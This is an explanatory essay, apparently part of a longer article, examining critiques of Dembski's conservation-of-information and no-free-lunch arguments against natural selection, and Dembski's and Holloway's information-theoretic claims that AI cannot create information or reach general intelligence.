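Some of Dembski's critics attacked a different part of the argument. The evolutionary biologist H. Allen Orr wrote that Dembski's proof "has nothing whatsoever to do with Darwinism". In *Review of William A. Dembski No Free Lunch* (2002), Orr objected, among other things, that the no free lunch theorem does not apply when the landscape changes over time. In the *New Yorker* in 2005, he argued instead that the theorem does not cover coevolution, in which species evolve in response to each other, as wolves and deer do. Häggström traces this objection to Wolpert himself, who had made it in a review of Dembski's book.

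Häggström thinks neither objection works. Wolpert and Macready had themselves proved a version of the theorem for landscapes that change. Häggström could not find a published version for coevolution, but he shows that one is easy to construct. In this version, the fitness of each genome depends on which other genomes exist at the time, and every possible assignment of fitness to these combinations is equally likely. Dembski could use either version in place of the original, but both would be irrelevant to biology because they also treat fitness as random.

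Felsenstein goes further and says that Orr and Wolpert conceded too much. By arguing that natural selection escapes the theorem through coevolution, they in effect accept that the theorem rules it out in the simple case of one species in a constant environment. Häggström and Felsenstein are right about this, because a breeder who selects for one trait under constant conditions gets results without any coevolution.

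Wolpert also complained that Dembski's treatment of the theorems was too vague to assess, calling it "written in jello". *Dembski "Displaces Darwinism" mathematically* (The Panda's Thumb, 2005) reports that Dembski sent out an email that year offering a new theorem about searching for a search, to fill in the chapter Wolpert had criticised. This was a reasonable response to a charge of vagueness. Häggström declined to discuss the new theorem, saying it made no difference to his argument, and a more precise theorem is indeed no help if its assumption about landscapes is false.

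### Why physics favours smooth landscapes

Felsenstein has tried to explain why the loose principle "similar causes, similar effects" holds. In 2014, after Dembski spoke about conservation of information at the University of Chicago, Felsenstein answered that white-noise landscapes basically do not exist "because physics". Forces weaken with distance. A typist's moving fingers exert a tiny gravitational pull on the eggs in somebody else's fridge, but not enough to move them. Similarly, a gene that affects toenails has little influence on a gene that affects nerves in the ear, because the two act in different places and probably at different times.

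In his article for the National Center for Science Education, Felsenstein illustrates the alternative with a world in which everything is encrypted. A family leaving on holiday would find that adjusting the thermostat unlocked the windows and turned on the taps. A combination lock, which Dembski and Marks use to explain why search is difficult, does behave like this, since two correct digits out of five do not open it part of the way. But such locks are unusual, because people have to design them carefully to get this result and sometimes fail.

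Possible sequences are much easier to search when sites in the genome interact weakly. A genome of 1,000 bases has about 10^602 possible sequences but only 3,000 single mutations. If the sites did not interact, testing each mutation once would identify the fittest sequence. By Dembski and Marks's measure, this search would have about 1,988 bits of active information relative to 3,000 random guesses, yet nobody would need to know the fittest sequence in advance. Real genes do interact, so real landscapes lie somewhere between this case and white noise.

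In March 2015, Felsenstein and Tom English applied the point about physics to the 2013 theorem of Dembski, Ewert and Marks, using a simple model in which organisms reproduce, mutate and move toward higher fitness. As Felsenstein explained later that year on Panda's Thumb, the theorem averages over many searches that make no sense as models of evolution, such as those that ignore fitness or prefer less fit genomes. Requiring fitness to affect survival and reproduction rules these out, and the remaining searches do much better than the average, even on a very rough fitness landscape. Physics helps them further by making the landscape smoother.

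Requiring that fitness matters is a good answer to the 2013 theorem, but it would not be enough without smoothness. On a white-noise landscape, the best of an organism's 3,000 neighbours is likely to be much fitter than a single random genome, but by the no free lunch theorem it is no fitter on average than the best of 3,000 genomes picked from anywhere. A hill climber can beat a blind search that keeps the best genome it finds only if neighbouring genomes tend to have similar fitness.

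### Ewert's reply

Ewert replied to Felsenstein and English at Evolution News & Views, stressing that they had not disputed the theorems. He argued that selection, replication and mutation are not enough without a suitable landscape, so a Darwinist must appeal to something beyond Darwinism, "such as laws or self-organization". He argued, for example, that a process that tends to produce birds is at least as improbable as the birds themselves, so explaining birds by evolution only moves the improbability to the process.

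Felsenstein replied that the "laws" might simply be those of physics and the "self-organization" simply reproduction, both of which Darwin's theory has always assumed.

Ewert's claim about birds is a version of the *p*/*q* bound, so it depends on the collection of processes from which nature is supposed to have drawn. If that collection includes processes that move at random or toward low fitness, then bird-making processes are rare in it, but this does not show how rare they are among processes in which organisms reproduce under the laws of physics. The smoothness due to physics may not be enough to account for birds, and Felsenstein does not calculate that it is enough. He says, correctly, that the theorems do not show that anything more is required.

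English had already pointed out in *Dembski's perennial misconception of fitness* (2013) that the fitness function is part of the problem in the usual no free lunch framework. Dembski, Ewert and Marks instead make it an "oracle" that belongs to the problem-solver. The landscape can then look like something evolution must have acquired, which makes it natural to ask how the searcher came to have such a good oracle. But a population of deer lives in its landscape rather than choosing it, and the deer that cope best there leave the most young.

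### The exchange in 2025

Dembski returned to Mount Improbable in two online posts in January 2025, suggesting that a mountain with gradual paths to the top may itself be improbable. Felsenstein replied the following month that smooth landscapes are vastly more probable than rough ones, and again gave as a reason that physical forces act locally.

Felsenstein also gave two arguments that don't depend on physics. The first is that evolution can lead a population into smoother parts of the landscape. In computer simulations by Lee Altenberg and others, selection reduced the interactions among genes, which made later improvements easier to find. The second is that we have evolved, so our ancestors' landscapes must have been smooth enough to allow it. This second argument assumes the point in dispute, and Felsenstein admits that it would not convince anyone who doubts that natural selection played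 a major part in our evolution.

Dembski responds to the point about smoothness in his *BIO-Complexity* monograph, published later in 2025. A participant in the discussion that Roy began, evidently Felsenstein, says Dembski attributes to him the claim that all fitness landscapes are smooth and then points to physical processes that are not smooth. The participant calls this a "gross straw-man argument" because he had claimed only that many landscapes are much smoother than white noise.

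If that is Dembski's reply, it misses the point. Real landscapes do have cliffs, since a change to a single base can cause a fatal disease, but natural selection can work as long as some neighbours of a working genome also work. Häggström adds that smoothness does not guarantee that evolution can reach the high peaks. Showing that it can't would require studying real landscapes, or realistic models of them.

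Whether evolution can find working sequences depends on how they are arranged as well as how rare they are. ID the Future cites an estimate by Douglas Axe, based on work with an enzyme, that only 1 in 10^77 sequences folds into a functional protein. This estimate measures rarity but not arrangement. Suppose that 1,024 of the 1,048,576 cells on the grid are "working" cells, so that the baseline is 1 in 1,024 for any arrangement. If the working cells form a complete row, a walker can go from one end to the other without leaving it. If they are scattered at random, only about 1 in 256 working cells has a working neighbour, and the walker is nearly always stuck.

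### Rosenhouse's book

The mathematician Jason Rosenhouse collected many of these criticisms in *The Failures of Mathematical Anti-Evolutionism* (2022). He argues that mathematical cases for design rest on a "Basic Argument from Improbability", which in Dembski's account means assigning equal probabilities to everything. He describes natural selection as a "conduit" that carries information from the environment into genomes, and dismisses the conservation theorems as "merely asking why the universe is as it is".

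In *The Success of Mathematics in Advancing Intelligent Design*, Dembski accuses Rosenhouse of misrepresenting intelligent design. One of his complaints is that Rosenhouse criticises the conservation theorems without stating them or citing the three main papers that contain them. If so, this is a real shortcoming in a book about the mathematics. Dembski also denies that the theorems depend on equal probabilities. He says that in the most important one, the baseline search and the better search can have any probabilities that give the target at least as good a chance as uniform sampling does.

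That is true of each search taken separately. But Dembski, Ewert and Marks then choose a search at random from the collection, and this step treats the searches equally. Dembski says that his approach tries to deal with "the probabilities as they actually are". To do that for evolution, he would need to know how probable different landscapes are under the laws of physics, which the theorems don't provide.

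Dembski also challenges the idea of a conduit by asking where exactly the environment holds the crucial information and how that information is structured. He calls Rosenhouse's answer "an article of faith" and quotes the philosopher Holmes Rolston, who does not support intelligent design. Rolston wrote that the know-how to make salt is already in sodium and chlorine, but the know-how to make haemoglobin and lemurs is not hidden in carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen. This counts against the idea that the information was there from the start. But in the same passage Rolston says the information in DNA once did not exist and built up through "incremental gains" over evolutionary history, which is hard to reconcile with a law of conservation.

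Much of the rest of the dispute is about biology. Rosenhouse says that every adaptation studied so far can be broken down into small mutational steps, though he grants that the evidence is circumstantial because evolution on Earth has happened only once. Dembski replies that biologists have not produced detailed pathways for complex structures such as the bacterial flagellum, the rotating tail that some bacteria use to swim. Behe's argument that such structures could not have evolved gradually concerns the shape of a real fitness landscape, so it has to be judged on biological evidence, and the conservation theorems do not strengthen it.

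### A question about physical law

Felsenstein observed in *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (The Panda's Thumb, 2009) that natural selection works if a designer made fitness landscapes smooth in advance. In 2014 he called Dembski and Marks's case an argument for theistic evolution, the view that God works through evolution, because it requires no intervention once the landscape exists. Dembski has described the same work as the most powerful theoretical challenge to Darwinian evolution that intelligent design has produced. But it can't be much of a challenge to natural selection if natural selection produces all adaptation once the laws of physics are in place.

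It is still fair to ask why the laws of physics allow evolution, and Rosenhouse's "merely" understates the question's importance. The essay *What Does the Study of Evolutionary Algorithms Contribute to the Design Debate?* discusses Rope Kojonen's 2021 book, *The Compatibility of Evolution and Design*, which argues that evolution has stringent preconditions. The essay reports that evolutionary programs usually give good results only after a lot of tuning, and only on problems with the right properties, which is some evidence that success is not automatic. However, a programmer has to solve a particular problem in a limited time, whereas evolution has no set problem and can proceed wherever the landscape allows.

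Turning the question into an argument for design requires showing that laws like ours are improbable. A uniform measure over landscapes can't show this, because physics does not set the fitness of each genome separately. If it did, the laws would be absurdly long. Even with only two levels of fitness and genomes of 1,000 bases, a typical white-noise landscape would take about 10^602 bits to write down. If shorter descriptions are more probable, as in one approach that statisticians have explored, then white noise is the least likely kind of landscape. That is not the only reasonable measure either, but it shows that the improbability of smooth landscapes depends completely on which measure is chosen.

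Felsenstein relies on a very general feature of physics, that distant things affect each other less strongly than near ones. Without it, there would be no separate organs for genes to influence, and probably no stable objects at all. So in a world with distinct, lasting things, the smoothness that helps evolution is not an extra coincidence. One may still wonder why there is such a world, and some people will answer that God made it. Felsenstein leaves the origin of physical law to cosmologists, and a biologist could accept any answer they gave without revising the account of natural selection.

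## How does natural selection put information into genomes?

A deer's survival depends on its genes, but also on wolves, weather and the food supply. Its survival is therefore outside feedback, a signal about the target that the system's own state does not determine. The amount of information in such signals depends on how finely they distinguish better from worse.

### One hundred switches

Suppose a machine has 100 two-way switches and runs properly at only one of their 2^100 settings. If the machine does nothing at any other setting, a person who tests a billion settings a second could need 40 trillion years to find the right one.

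Now suppose the machine always runs, a dial shows its speed, and each switch affects the speed independently of the others. The person flips one switch, leaves it if the speed rises, flips it back if the speed falls, and goes on to the next. After 100 trials, every switch is in the correct position.

Picking one setting out of 2^100 takes 100 bits. The dial provides exactly 100, because each trial has two equally likely results, better or worse, and so gives one bit. In the all-or-nothing version, the result is almost certain to be "no", so the person learns almost nothing from each trial. The table also includes a middle case, in which the speed rises only when all ten switches in a group are right.

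| What raises the speed | Trials needed, at most | Bits gained per trial |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 switches right together | about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 8 × 10^−29 |
| A group of ten right together | about 10,000 | about 0.01 |
| Any single switch right | 100 | 1 |

The dial only measures speed, and nobody has to have stored the right setting in it.

Herbert Wilf and Warren Ewens used a larger version of the easy case to argue that evolution has had plenty of time. Their model has 20,000 genes, each with a 1-in-40 chance per round of finding a beneficial mutation, and it keeps every improvement. The model improves all the genes in about 390 rounds. In *Time and Information in Evolution* (2012), Ewert, Dembski and colleagues object that real genes interact. If the model rewards only pairs of correct changes, their formula gives about 14,700 rounds. They add that in humans even a strongly beneficial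 mutation has at most a 1-in-100 chance of spreading, because most such mutations are lost by chance while still rare.

These are good reasons not to treat 390 rounds as an estimate of how long evolution takes. Ewert and colleagues also argue that the model needs an oracle that knows the final target, whereas natural selection responds only to a mutation's present effect. But a present effect is enough if each change is useful when it appears. A mutation that sharpens an animal's eyesight can spread because it helps the animal now, whatever eyes later evolve. Foresight would be necessary only if a mutation had to spread before it was useful.

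### Two bits in 84 generations

In an article for the National Center for Science Education, Felsenstein considers a population with four alleles, or variants, at one position in the DNA. The variants are the bases A, C, G and T, and each is present in a quarter of the population. Organisms with C have 10% higher fitness than the rest, so the ratio of C to the other three combined grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. The ratio starts at 1 to 3. Since 1.1^84 is about 3,000, it reaches about 1,000 to 1 after 84 generations, and 99.9% of the population then has C.

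The Shannon entropy at this position falls from 2 bits to about 0.01, a gain of nearly 2 bits of information. Felsenstein grants that this is far below the 500 bits Dembski requires for specified complexity, but the same process can act at many positions. If their effects were independent, about 250 positions would be enough.

A fall in entropy doesn't by itself show that a population has gained information about anything, because three of the four alleles can die out by chance in a small population. Under selection, though, which allele survives depends on the environment. Suppose there are four equally likely environments, each favouring a different base. After 84 generations of selection, someone who reads a single copy of the gene can identify the environment with 99.9% accuracy. The gene and the environment then share nearly 2 bits of mutual information, whereas they would share none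 if the surviving allele had been determined by chance alone.

*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) builds a general measure on the same idea. A cactus is evidence of a dry climate because a dry climate makes cacti more likely. The measure is within 4 bits of log2(Ω/*Q*), where Ω is the number of possible types of organism and *Q* is the number of types at least as fit as the one observed.

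Counting the sites where a mutation would do harm and crediting each with 2 bits is a common shortcut that can greatly overestimate how much information selection has put into a genome. On a white-noise landscape, where a sequence's fitness is unrelated to that of its neighbours, a genome of 5 million sites gets stuck after only about 17 beneficial mutations. Any further mutation would be harmful, so the shortcut gives 10 million bits, even though selection has never altered almost all of the sequence. A genome that is fitter than its 15 million single-mutation neighbours probably ranks near the top 1 in 15 million of all sequences, which is worth about 24 bits. Selection can therefore put a lot of information into a genome only if the landscape is fairly smooth.

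### A proof with two specifications

In *No Free Lunch*, Dembski offered a proof that natural causes cannot increase specified information. Felsenstein objects that the proof uses one specification before a change and a different one after it.

His example is again the scrambled photograph, which no longer looks like a flower. Dembski's proof gives it a new description, "looks like a flower when unscrambled by this rule". The rule pairs each picture with exactly one other, so this description fits exactly as many pictures as "looks like a flower" does. The two descriptions are equally improbable, so unscrambling the picture seems to add no information.

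To find out whether selection improves genomes, we have to ask both before and after whether the sequence codes for a fit organism. Unscrambling a gene turns a sequence that doesn't into one that does, so by this standard it adds specified information. Wesley Elsberry and Jeffrey Shallit had already pointed out that the new description also violates Dembski's requirement that a specification come from independent background knowledge, because it refers to the scrambling rule itself.

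Dembski does consider that a process might add information, and says we must then count the information in the process as well. In the flower example, the unscrambling rule would account for the gain. But counting this way also changes the claim, because the specified information in a genome can then increase as long as something outside the genome supplies it.

### ev and its vivisection

In 2000, the molecular biologist Thomas Schneider published ev, a simulation that lets users measure this outside supply. Cells control their genes with proteins that bind to particular sites in the DNA. In a standard run, the genome has 256 positions and 16 of them are binding sites, so locating the sites takes log2(256/16) = 4 bits per site. The genome also encodes a recogniser that has to find them.

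At first the sequences are random, so the sites share no pattern. Organisms whose recognisers miss sites or bind in the wrong places tend to die, and mutated copies of the others replace them. By 1,000 generations, the pattern contains about 4 bits per site. If the user then turns selection off, the pattern decays. The same calculation for *E. coli*, with about 4,000 genes in 4.6 million positions, predicts about 10.2 bits for the sites where the cell begins to read a gene, and Schneider measured 10.35.

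Montañez, Ewert, Dembski and Marks responded in 2010 with what they called a vivisection of ev. They concluded that the program exploits existing sources of information, including the structure of the recogniser and well-tuned settings, and gives little evidence that a Darwinian search can generate anything new. Schneider replied that they had analysed the information needed to locate the sites, which the environment fixes, and ignored the information in the sites' sequences, which starts at zero and rises. He also pointed out that he had never called the search unguided, since selection guides it.

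Marks replied in 2011 that his side agreed with Schneider that the genome extracts information from its environment. Schneider took this to settle the dispute, and it does settle whether genomes gain information. "A Vivisection of the ev Computer Organism" is right that ev would work less well with a badly designed recogniser or badly chosen settings, but this concerns how efficiently the genome gains information, not whether it does.

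The exchange also helps answer Dembski, who challenged Rosenhouse to say exactly where the environment holds its information. In ev, the information is in the length of the genome and the number of sites the genome needs. These two numbers are not a message and do not specify the sequences that evolve.

### Answers the programmer does not know

Schneider knew where the binding sites were, so his program is an easier target for the charge that programmers smuggle in the answer than the shortest-network programs that Marks, Ewert and Dembski examined. Finding the shortest network is known as the Steiner tree problem.

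Four towns at the corners of a square with 1 km sides can be connected by 3 km of road along three of the sides. Two diagonal roads that cross in the middle total only 2.83 km, and the shortest network, which has two junctions inside the square, totals 2.73 km. An evolutionary program can find the shortest network by adding up the road lengths in each candidate network and favouring shorter totals. Its programmer does not need to know that the shortest network has two junctions.

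The same program also works on sets of points its programmer has never seen, so it cannot have all the answers stored. Roy recalls that Sal Cordova, a supporter of intelligent design, insisted that such a program only repeated what its programmer had put in. Cordova had the code but failed to find the solution the program found.

The positions of the towns and the rules of geometry determine the shortest network in advance, so a defender of Dembski could say that the programmer put the answer in. But in this sense, the claim means only that the problem has an answer, which is true of every problem anyone can solve.

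Felsenstein makes the same point about deer. Deer that escape wolves leave more young, without anything comparing them with a design. He also cites Karl Sims's simulations from the 1990s, in which creatures made of connected blocks evolved unexpected ways of swimming and hopping. Sims selected them for effective movement but did not specify how they should move.

### Speed limits

Long before the intelligent design movement began, the geneticist Motoo Kimura calculated how fast selection adds information to genomes. *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (Kimura, 1961) measures genetic information by its improbability in bits, as Dembski did in 1997. The gain is 2 bits when an allele spreads from a quarter of the population to all of it. As it spreads, organisms with the old alleles leave fewer offspring. Kimura showed that the rate of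 gain is proportional to this loss of offspring and is about 0.29 bits per generation in a typical case. At that rate, animals would have gained around 10^8 bits since the start of the Cambrian period, which he put at 500 million years ago.

A simple argument suggests a limit on how fast selection can add information to a species' genome. If each pair has 16 young and the population is stable, an average of two, or one in eight, survive to breed. Choosing one in eight provides 3 bits of information. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives this argument in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* and puts the limit for mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation. An addendum reports that simulations with sexual reproduction did not agree with this limit.

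The physicist David MacKay had explained why in 1999. In his model, a genome is a string of *G* bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation, and only the fitter half survives. Without sex, the population gains up to about 1 bit per generation. With sex, it can gain around √*G*, which is 10,000 bits for a genome of 10^8 bits. In a random population of such genomes, the number of good bits typically varies by about 5,000 either side of the average, so removing the less fit half raises the average by thousands. Sex then restores most of the variation by reshuffling the survivors' genes. Without sex, good mutations in separate lines of descent cannot combine in one genome, and most are lost when their lines die out.

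Robert Worden, who derived a limit of about 1 bit per generation in 1995, rejects this result. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, calls MacKay's additive fitness absurd. He argues that the enzymes in a chain of reactions all have to work, so their contributions to fitness should multiply. That change alone would not restore the older limit, because MacKay's model uses only the ranking of the organisms, which would stay the same if every good bit multiplied fitness by the same factor. Worden's argument is stronger for protein folding, where the effect of one change can depend heavily on the others. He also measures something different, the information expressed in bodies and behaviour, so the two limits are not directly comparable.

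The most general result is by Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of outcomes from what they would be without selection. A site has 2 bits if selection guarantees one of the four bases, and a small fraction of a bit if selection only slightly biases which base appears. These fractions add up across sites, and in one of their simulations 1,000 sites with about 0.088 bits each held 88 bits in total.

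They prove that the gain per generation, averaged over the population's possible histories, is at most *k* × *N* × *C*. *N* is the population size, and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. *C*, the cost of selection, measures in bits how unevenly the organisms reproduce. If half the population produces all the offspring, and each parent in that half has the same number, *C* is 1.

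Selection comes close to this limit only when it is weak. Suppose a new allele has a single copy in a population of 100, so without selection it has a 1% chance of taking over. If only its carrier can breed, it takes over at once and the population gains log2 100, or 6.6 bits. The cost is also 6.6, so the population gains only 1 bit per unit of cost, whereas under weak selection it can gain up to *N* bits per unit. Kimura and Worden arrived at much stricter limits because their models left out chance.

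With a population of 10,000, two parents and a cost of 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation, about 2,000 times Kimura's rate. At that rate, selection could fill a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some later reversed. Their proof covers the standard models of constant-size populations. It gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that useful mutations will be available. They also have no equally general result for how much information selection can maintain against new mutations.

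### Closed systems

According to Dembski's 2002 law, complex specified information does not increase in an isolated system of natural causes. *An Algorithmic Information Theory Challenge to Intelligent Design* (Devine 2014) argues that this law restates the second law of thermodynamics. Devine replaces Dembski's measure with one based on algorithmic information, which counts how many bits shorter an object's description is than a random object's. By this measure, 200 heads in a row have about 192 bits of order. The second law prevents this kind of order from increasing in a closed system.

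But the Earth is an open system. Lodestone, a natural magnet, becomes ordered as it cools and gives off heat. Living things use energy from the sun to build ordered structures, and they also give off heat. Devine concludes that the law is true of closed systems and irrelevant to life on Earth.

This refutes the 2002 law if we accept Devine's measure, but it does not explain adaptation. Sunlight also reaches the lifeless Moon, and a genome consisting entirely of As would be very orderly but useless. The data-processing inequality is a closer comparison, since it implies that genomes could not gain information about their surroundings if they were only copied, shuffled and mutated at random, with no differences in survival or reproduction. Selection avoids this limit because which organisms survive in each generation is new data about those surroundings.

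### Transfer or creation?

According to Felsenstein on The Panda's Thumb, Dembski and Marks see natural selection as transferring information from the fitness landscape into the genome rather than creating it. Biologists describe selection in both ways. Peck and Waxman say that selection creates information, while the review *The use of information theory in evolutionary biology* (2011) addresses how molecules acquired it.

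In the four-allele example, the environment favours C from the start, and the genes come to reflect this over 84 generations. We can say that selection created nearly 2 bits, because the genes did not have them before, or that it transferred them from the environment, because C was already the best allele. The first description covers only the genes and the second covers the whole system, but both predict the same result from any experiment, so to this extent the dispute is about words.

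"Transfer" is slightly misleading, though, because the environment loses no information. Selection is more like surveying a coastline, which adds information to the map without changing the coast. Nobody infers from an accurate map that someone must have written the information into the coast.

The conservation of information argument also includes the substantive claim that the information already existed. This is plausible for a fixed environment, such as a desert that favours plants that store water, but much less plausible when the environment consists of other organisms. How fast a deer needs to run depends on wolves, and wolves evolved to be fast partly because they chased deer. Coevolution was not needed to answer the no free lunch theorem, but it matters here because before deer and wolves existed, no environment favoured a particular speed for deer. The conservation theorems do not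 show that the early universe fixed this outcome in advance, and mutation and survival are partly matters of chance.

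## How have intelligent design authors applied the argument to AI?

The main intelligent design authors to apply the argument to AI are Dembski and Eric Holloway, who has a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering from Baylor University, where Marks teaches. They have argued that no AI system can get beyond what people put into it. But if survival can carry information from the environment into genomes, measurements and test results might do the same for an AI system.

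In an online discussion headed *Eric Holloway*, Holloway wrote that if intelligent design is correct, humans can create information and machines can't. He added that even unscrupulous rulers would then have to preserve humanity, because machines could not replace it. His articles for Mind Matters try to show from information theory alone that machines can't create information.

### The data-processing argument

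Holloway set out his first argument in *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?* (Mind Matters, 2019). He was answering Ray Kurzweil, an AI researcher who popularised the singularity, a future in which AI improves itself indefinitely. Holloway compares recent progress in AI to a drive from Maryland towards the United Kingdom, which goes well until the road reaches the Atlantic.

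Holloway argues that AI has advanced mainly through more data and faster processors, since its basic techniques are decades old. He then applies the data-processing inequality. AI is a form of processing, so it can't increase the information a dataset contains about anything else, and more information requires more data. Even with unlimited data, progress depends on processor speed. Processors get faster as transistors get smaller, and transistors can't shrink forever. He concludes that "unlimited self-improving AI is impossible".

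The inequality itself is sound. Suppose a friend tells the player on the grid that the mark is in the top half. That provides 1 of the 20 bits needed to locate it, and thinking about the remark can't produce a second. But the player can also look at a cell. If each cell's number shows its exact distance to the mark, looking at a corner cell narrows the search to a diagonal of at most 1,024 cells, which provides at least 10 bits.

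Holloway allows for new data of this kind, so the inequality no longer limits anything. His conclusion depends instead on how far transistors can improve. But people can also get more computing by building more chips or writing more efficient programs, and a self-improving AI is supposed to be good at writing programs. There must be a physical limit, so Holloway is right if "unlimited" means without end. He doesn't estimate how capable a system would be at that limit, and such a system could be far more capable than people.

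### The entropy argument

Holloway (2023), in *Can AI Create its Own Information?*, gives a shorter proof that uses Shannon entropy. He starts from the theorem that applying a function *F* to a random variable *X* can't increase its entropy: H(*F*(*X*)) ≤ H(*X*). Let *D* be a dataset written by people, *T* the training that turns it into a model, and *G* the step in which the model generates new data. Then

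H(*G*(*T*(*D*))) ≤ H(*T*(*D*)) ≤ H(*D*).

Holloway infers that AI never creates new information, whatever the dataset or algorithm, and calls the singularity a "mathematically refuted religion".

The theorem holds for deterministic functions, which always give the same output for the same input. Such a function can merge possibilities but can't split them. For example, a die roll has about 2.58 bits of entropy, and reporting only whether it came up odd or even leaves 1 bit.

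Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, don't usually work this way. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and a random-number generator picks one. The text therefore depends on the random numbers *R* as well as the dataset, and the correct limit is H(*D*) + H(*R*). If a model prints simulated coin tosses, its output can easily have more entropy than its training data. Training usually involves random choices too, such as the order of the examples.

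This refutes the proof, but it is no reason to expect superintelligence, because random numbers don't make a model smarter. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and a more capable system can be more or less predictable. For example, three models might take the same test of 100 true-or-false questions many times.

| How the model answers | Entropy of its answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
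| Guesses at random | 100 bits | 50 |
| Always correctly | 0 bits | 100 |
| Always wrongly | 0 bits | 0 |

A model that went from guessing to perfect scores would lose 100 bits of entropy. So even if Holloway were right that entropy falls every time a model trains and generates, the model could still be improving.

Holloway has a stronger argument that does account for randomness. Mind Matters summarises it as a law that "no combination of randomness and determinism can create mutual information". This resembles Dembski's 1997 claim that chance and necessity can't produce specified information, even together. Stated correctly, the law is that a system with only the data *X* and random numbers unconnected with *Y* can't increase its information about *Y*.

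Without that condition, the law is false. A camera works by ordinary physical causes, yet once the shutter opens and light from the landscape reaches the film, the film shares a great deal of information with the landscape. An AI system that has a camera or runs experiments can gain information about the world in the same way.

An October 2025 article on Mind Matters uses algorithmic information in its case against artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities across the board. Its footnote gives the inequality K(*f*(*x*)) ≤ K(*x*) + *c*, where K is the length of the shortest program for an object and *c* depends on the function *f* but not on *x*. This means that running a program on some data can add little more algorithmic information than the length of the program. The inequality is correct, but algorithmic information doesn't measure ability, since random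 noise has more of it than almost anything useful. The article grants that powerful enough machines could achieve AGI if intelligence is only computation. Its case therefore depends on the view that human intelligence is more than computation.

A critic in the online discussion *We Are Mystified by Eric Holloway* accused Holloway of "equivocating different types of information". The accusation seems partly justified, since each inequality in the articles is a theorem about a particular quantity, but none of those quantities measures the ability to solve problems.

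### Creations and creators

Dembski argues more broadly in *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction* that AGI is unattainable and that people who await it are worshipping something they made themselves. The essay uses a lot of religious language, but he describes it as mainly a philosophical and scientific critique.

Dembski names Satan's rebellion against God, Darwinian evolution and AGI as three main cases in which a creation is said to exceed its creator "in order of being." As he describes them, the Darwinian account is that a lifeless universe produced conscious beings without any plan to do so, and the AGI account is that people build machines that then make themselves far superior to people. He thinks both accounts are wrong.

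No critic of intelligent design seems to have published a full comparison examining whether conservation-of-information arguments about AI repeat the mistakes of those about evolution. The closest is probably a blog essay by segyges, *counting arguments and ai*. It begins with creationist calculations of how improbable a protein is, because the error is "best-studied" there, then moves on to computer science and finally AI. It covers the misuse of counting arguments, a topic related to the dispute over averages but narrower than conservation of information.

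Students often surpass their teachers, and Dembski considers this apparent exception to his principle. Isaac Newton, for example, surpassed Isaac Barrow, who taught him at Cambridge. Dembski replies that Barrow did not create Newton, who brought talents of his own. This is a fair answer, but it makes the principle depend on whether everything the student has came from the teacher. Newton also learned from prisms and the motions of the planets, and a machine that can make observations may likewise learn things its builders never knew.

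### Human oracles

In computer science, an oracle is an outside source that gives an algorithm answers. Alan Turing introduced the idea in his 1938 doctoral dissertation, and Dembski's example is an oracle that supplies tomorrow's share price. He argues that people are the oracles for language models, which will decay unless people keep feeding them new information, as well as building them and writing their training data. A true AGI would have to grow without such help, so he calls this dependence on people "the death knell for AGI".

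This combines two claims, that a model needs information from outside and that the information must come from people. The first is plausible for many kinds of learning, but the second doesn't follow from it, because an oracle in Turing's sense need not be a mind. A thermometer or a laboratory instrument can supply information that a program can't work out by itself.

Dembski's own essay contains a counterexample. He describes how AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, got better at chess, shogi and Go by playing millions of games against itself "without ongoing human intervention". He answers that board games are easy to represent in a computer and have clear measures of good and bad play, whereas the real world is messy. That is a serious objection to treating AlphaZero as a step towards AGI, but it is about how widely the method applies. In making it, Dembski concedes that a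 system can sometimes improve without a person continually supplying new information.

Dembski also accepts that human creativity needs oracles. He quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who struggled with a problem for fifteen days and later had a key idea as he stepped onto an omnibus. Dembski suggests that people receive such ideas from beyond themselves, as a radio receives a symphony. He argues that a purely mechanical world would have no such oracles because all its information would be "internal and self-generated".

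That might be true of the world as a whole, but it isn't true of the things in it. A weather station, for example, is a machine that gets information from the air around it. Poincaré's account also fits a simpler explanation. He wrote that he tried many combinations, that ideas collided until some locked together, and that he checked the omnibus idea when he got home. This sounds a lot like what Medawar called guesswork followed by testing.

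### A fixed space

Dembski also argues mathematically that language models can't be creative. He says their networks are confined to a space with a fixed number of dimensions, so whatever they produce is a combination of a fixed set of ingredients. He adds that these combinations are "convex", meaning weighted averages, and that they converge on "a point of mediocrity". He thinks real creativity adds a new dimension.

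A space with a fixed number of dimensions can contain things nobody has seen before. Every place on a map can be described by its distance north and distance east, including places nobody has visited. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments can produce about 10^4,699 different texts that are 1,000 items long, and people have written almost none of them. *Hamlet* was new even though Shakespeare wrote it with existing letters. Dembski's theory of search is consistent with this, since it starts with a fixed set of possibilities and treats finding the right one as the achievement.

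The claim about averages would be more damaging if it were true, but neural networks include steps that are not weighted sums. For example, a staircase light with two switches may be on only when exactly one of them is up. No weighted sum of the switch positions can reproduce this rule, but a very small neural network can. A model's probabilities for the next word do lie in a simplex, the kind of shape Dembski describes, because they can't be negative and they add up to 1. But a point in a simplex doesn't have to be near the middle, and a model that gives one word a probability of 98% is close to a corner.

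As evidence, Dembski quotes the abstract of a study of model collapse, in which models trained over several generations on model output lose variety and accuracy. The version published in *Nature* by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, refers to "indiscriminate use" of such output. The study supports Dembski's claim that models can deteriorate when they learn from their own output. It doesn't show that preventing this requires a person, because a test or measurement might also separate good output from bad.

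On ID the Future in January 2026, Dembski claimed that conservation of information rules out a self-taught superintelligence. He ended the same answer with a much weaker claim, citing "preliminary indications" that language models are not the way to reach one. He also challenged doubters to ask a model for a new theorem good enough to earn a university post, though he admitted he was being a little facetious.

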